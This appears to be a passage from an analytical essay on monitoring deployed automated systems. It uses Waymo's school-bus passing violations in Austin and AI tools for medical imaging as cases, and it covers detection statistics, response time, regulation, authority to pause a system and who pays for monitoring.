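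Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. If true, this is good evidence that the cars now behave better, at least in Austin. The district had counted an average of 1.5 violations a week in autumn 2025. About 20 school weeks passed between April and early November, so the old rate would have produced about 30 violations. By the *3/n* rule, finding none in 20 weeks suggests a rate below about 0.15 a week. The comparison assumes that Waymo still drove near school buses as often, and that the district's cameras and citations continued as before. A citation count can also miss violations. For example, the first event that Waymo's own monitoring found did not lead to a citation.

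The same reply makes the November fix look less effective. If the incidents stopped in March along with the citations, most of them must have happened between mid-November and March, a period of at most about 16 school weeks. In that case, the weekly rate probably fell by less than half after the fix, unless Waymo had many more cars on the road by then. Later changes would have to explain most of the improvement.

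Waymo also defended its cars more broadly in a statement to Fox 7 Austin, reported in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, saying that they had 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers. Like the company's figure for serious crashes, this average doesn't show how the cars behave around stopped school buses. Human drivers are also a low standard here, since the district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. A safety case would need different evidence to show that the cars stay stopped for school buses than to show that they are safer than human drivers.

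### Evidence that would have shown the problem sooner

By mid-January, the district had counted enough violations to show that the fix had not largely solved the problem. It had recorded five more since its November letter, a period of about five school weeks excluding holidays. If the fix had removed 90% of violations, the expected number would have been 0.75, and the chance of five or more about 0.1%. The count was also consistent with the fix having done nothing, in which case the expected number was about 7.5. These figures assume that the violations were independent and that all five happened in that period.

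Waymo and the district could have agreed in advance to treat the fix as inadequate if, for example, the cameras recorded three violations in the first three school weeks after 17 November. If the fix had removed 90% of violations, this rule would have had about a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. If the fix had not worked at all, the rule would have had about an 83% chance of raising an alarm by about mid-December.

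A rate per encounter would be more informative than a rate per week, because the number of cars and their routes change. To count encounters, Waymo could match its records of where its cars were with the district's records of when and where buses extended their stop arms, if the district provided them. The count should not rely on the cars' own detections, which would leave out any bus that the software failed to recognise. If Waymo's cars met 200 stopped buses a week, it would take 15 weeks without a violation to show with 95% confidence that they pass fewer than one in 1,000.

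The parking-lot test was much weaker evidence. It lasted four hours, and a parking lot has none of the passing traffic that surrounded the car on 12 January.

### What laws and standards require

Federal crash reporting provides only part of the evidence a safety case needs. When a Waymo struck a child near a school on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required crash report five days later. The reporting order covers only crashes, so it does not apply when a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025 after video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

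UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products, links monitoring more directly to the safety case. It calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. In the school-bus example, the indicator could be the share of encounters in which a car passes an extended stop arm. A violation would count against the claim even if nobody was hurt.

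US rules require manufacturers and hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, but a missed bleed that nobody connects to the software will not lead to a report. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidelines also emphasise monitoring performance in real use, as Dolin and colleagues note, but the guidelines are not binding.

The FDA also lets a manufacturer plan certain software changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Awais and Rehman warn that this does not allow hospitals to modify a device as they like. A hospital can and should test a tool on its own patients, and it may be able to adjust the threshold, depending on the product. Retraining the model almost always requires the vendor and a regulatory review. A hospital whose monitor raises an alarm can therefore stop using the tool or restrict it to certain scans, but usually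 can't repair it.

Once the European Union AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a system's provider, usually the company that develops it, will have to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, following a written monitoring plan. Neither the Act nor UL 4600 sets a general maximum error rate or a minimum number of labels, so a plan could comply and still collect too few labels to detect a serious decline in performance.

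Many US medical AI tools appear to have no monitoring plan. A review cited by Dolin and colleagues in 2025 found that 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had one, but this figure does not cover tools registered since then. It also doesn't measure how many tools are actually monitored, because a hospital may monitor a tool whose vendor has no plan, and a vendor may not follow its plan.

### Harm before the alarm

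One objection is that monitoring finds harm only after it has happened. This is true of any monitor that counts errors, but the amount of harm depends on how fast the company or hospital responds as well as on how fast the monitor detects the fault. The number of errors before a fault ends is roughly

*errors needed to raise an alarm + errors per week × weeks needed to respond*

Waymo took longer to respond to the fault than to detect it. Its monitoring identified the first known event on 22 September, and all 12 citations that the company linked to the fault came after that date. Waymo completed the fix eight weeks after that event. Engineers did not understand the cause until October, so Waymo could not have prevented all 12 citations, but a faster response would probably have prevented more of them than a more sensitive monitor would have.

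A company can also limit harm by giving new software to a few cars first. If only a tenth of Waymo's fleet had received the August release, the same eight weeks would have produced about one citation instead of 12. However, a rare fault takes about ten times as long to appear in a tenth of the fleet, and the company might install the release on every car before the first violation occurs.

Monitors can also count events less serious than the harm they are meant to prevent. If a car illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child, the violation is a warning of a worse outcome while there is still time to act. Imaging software that works alone gives fewer such warnings, because a missed bleed may harm the patient directly. A hospital can reduce this risk by first running a silent trial, in which the software reads scans but its results are not used in patient care.

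### Who can stop the system

An alarm is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on it. In its November letter, Austin's school district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it had stopped or planned to. Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company had the most data about the problem, but it was not a neutral judge of whether a pause was necessary, because a pause would have cost it revenue.

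One argument against a pause was that some passengers would have travelled instead in cars driven by people, who also pass school buses. Waymo could have tested this argument by comparing how often its cars and human drivers passed the buses they met. It could also have kept its cars away from bus routes at school times, which would have cost less than a full suspension.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, a regulator with more power, called Waymo's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" when it banned them from freeways in November 2026, CBS News reports. The ban will stay until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo can collect that evidence without returning driverless cars to freeways, because it can still test there with a specialist behind the wheel. A hospital can likewise collect evidence after an alarm by running its software silently while radiologists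 read every scan.

Hospitals can decide who has authority over a tool before they install it. Awais and Rehman recommend that each hospital name who is responsible for the tool, who reviews its performance and who can pause or retire it. The hospital should also agree with the vendor and clinical users on how to share liability. Someone who can pause the tool but must also meet a waiting-time target may hesitate to pause it, so an alarm should pause the tool automatically and a person should decide whether to restart it.

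### Who pays for monitoring

Hospitals often pay for monitoring while vendors earn money from the tool. Awais and Rehman suggest starting with a small team consisting of a radiologist, an IT representative, a medical physicist, a quality and safety lead and a contact at the vendor. Larger programmes may also need dedicated data scientists. Awais and Rehman argue that hospitals should weigh these costs against benefits such as fewer unnecessary alerts and earlier detection of a decline.

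In the head-scan example, re-reading 50 scans a week at 5 to 22 minutes each would take a radiologist between 4 and 18 hours. At a hospital where the software clears 1,000 scans a week, monitoring uses about 5% of the reading time saved. At a hospital where it clears only 100, monitoring uses half. Both hospitals need about the same number of labels to detect a given rise in errors, so monitoring is a much greater burden for the smaller one.

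Small hospitals could share the work of labelling scans. The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI that monitors how imaging tools perform in practice. If 20 hospitals each labelled 50 scans a week, they would have 1,000 in total, enough to detect a fault that a software update had introduced at all of them. But the pooled results could hide a problem with a new scanner at one hospital, so that hospital would still need its own labels.

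A vendor can more easily pay for the shared part because it can spread the cost across the many hospitals that buy the same tool. Hospitals can require the vendor to pay in their contracts, along with access to the results and prompt notice of software changes. Hospitals should still choose the scans and control the labels, since the vendor has a financial interest in a low error rate.

Waymo owns all the cars in its recall and pays for its own field monitoring, so one company bears much of the cost. But the school district supplied the camera evidence, seven buses and staff time for the December test.
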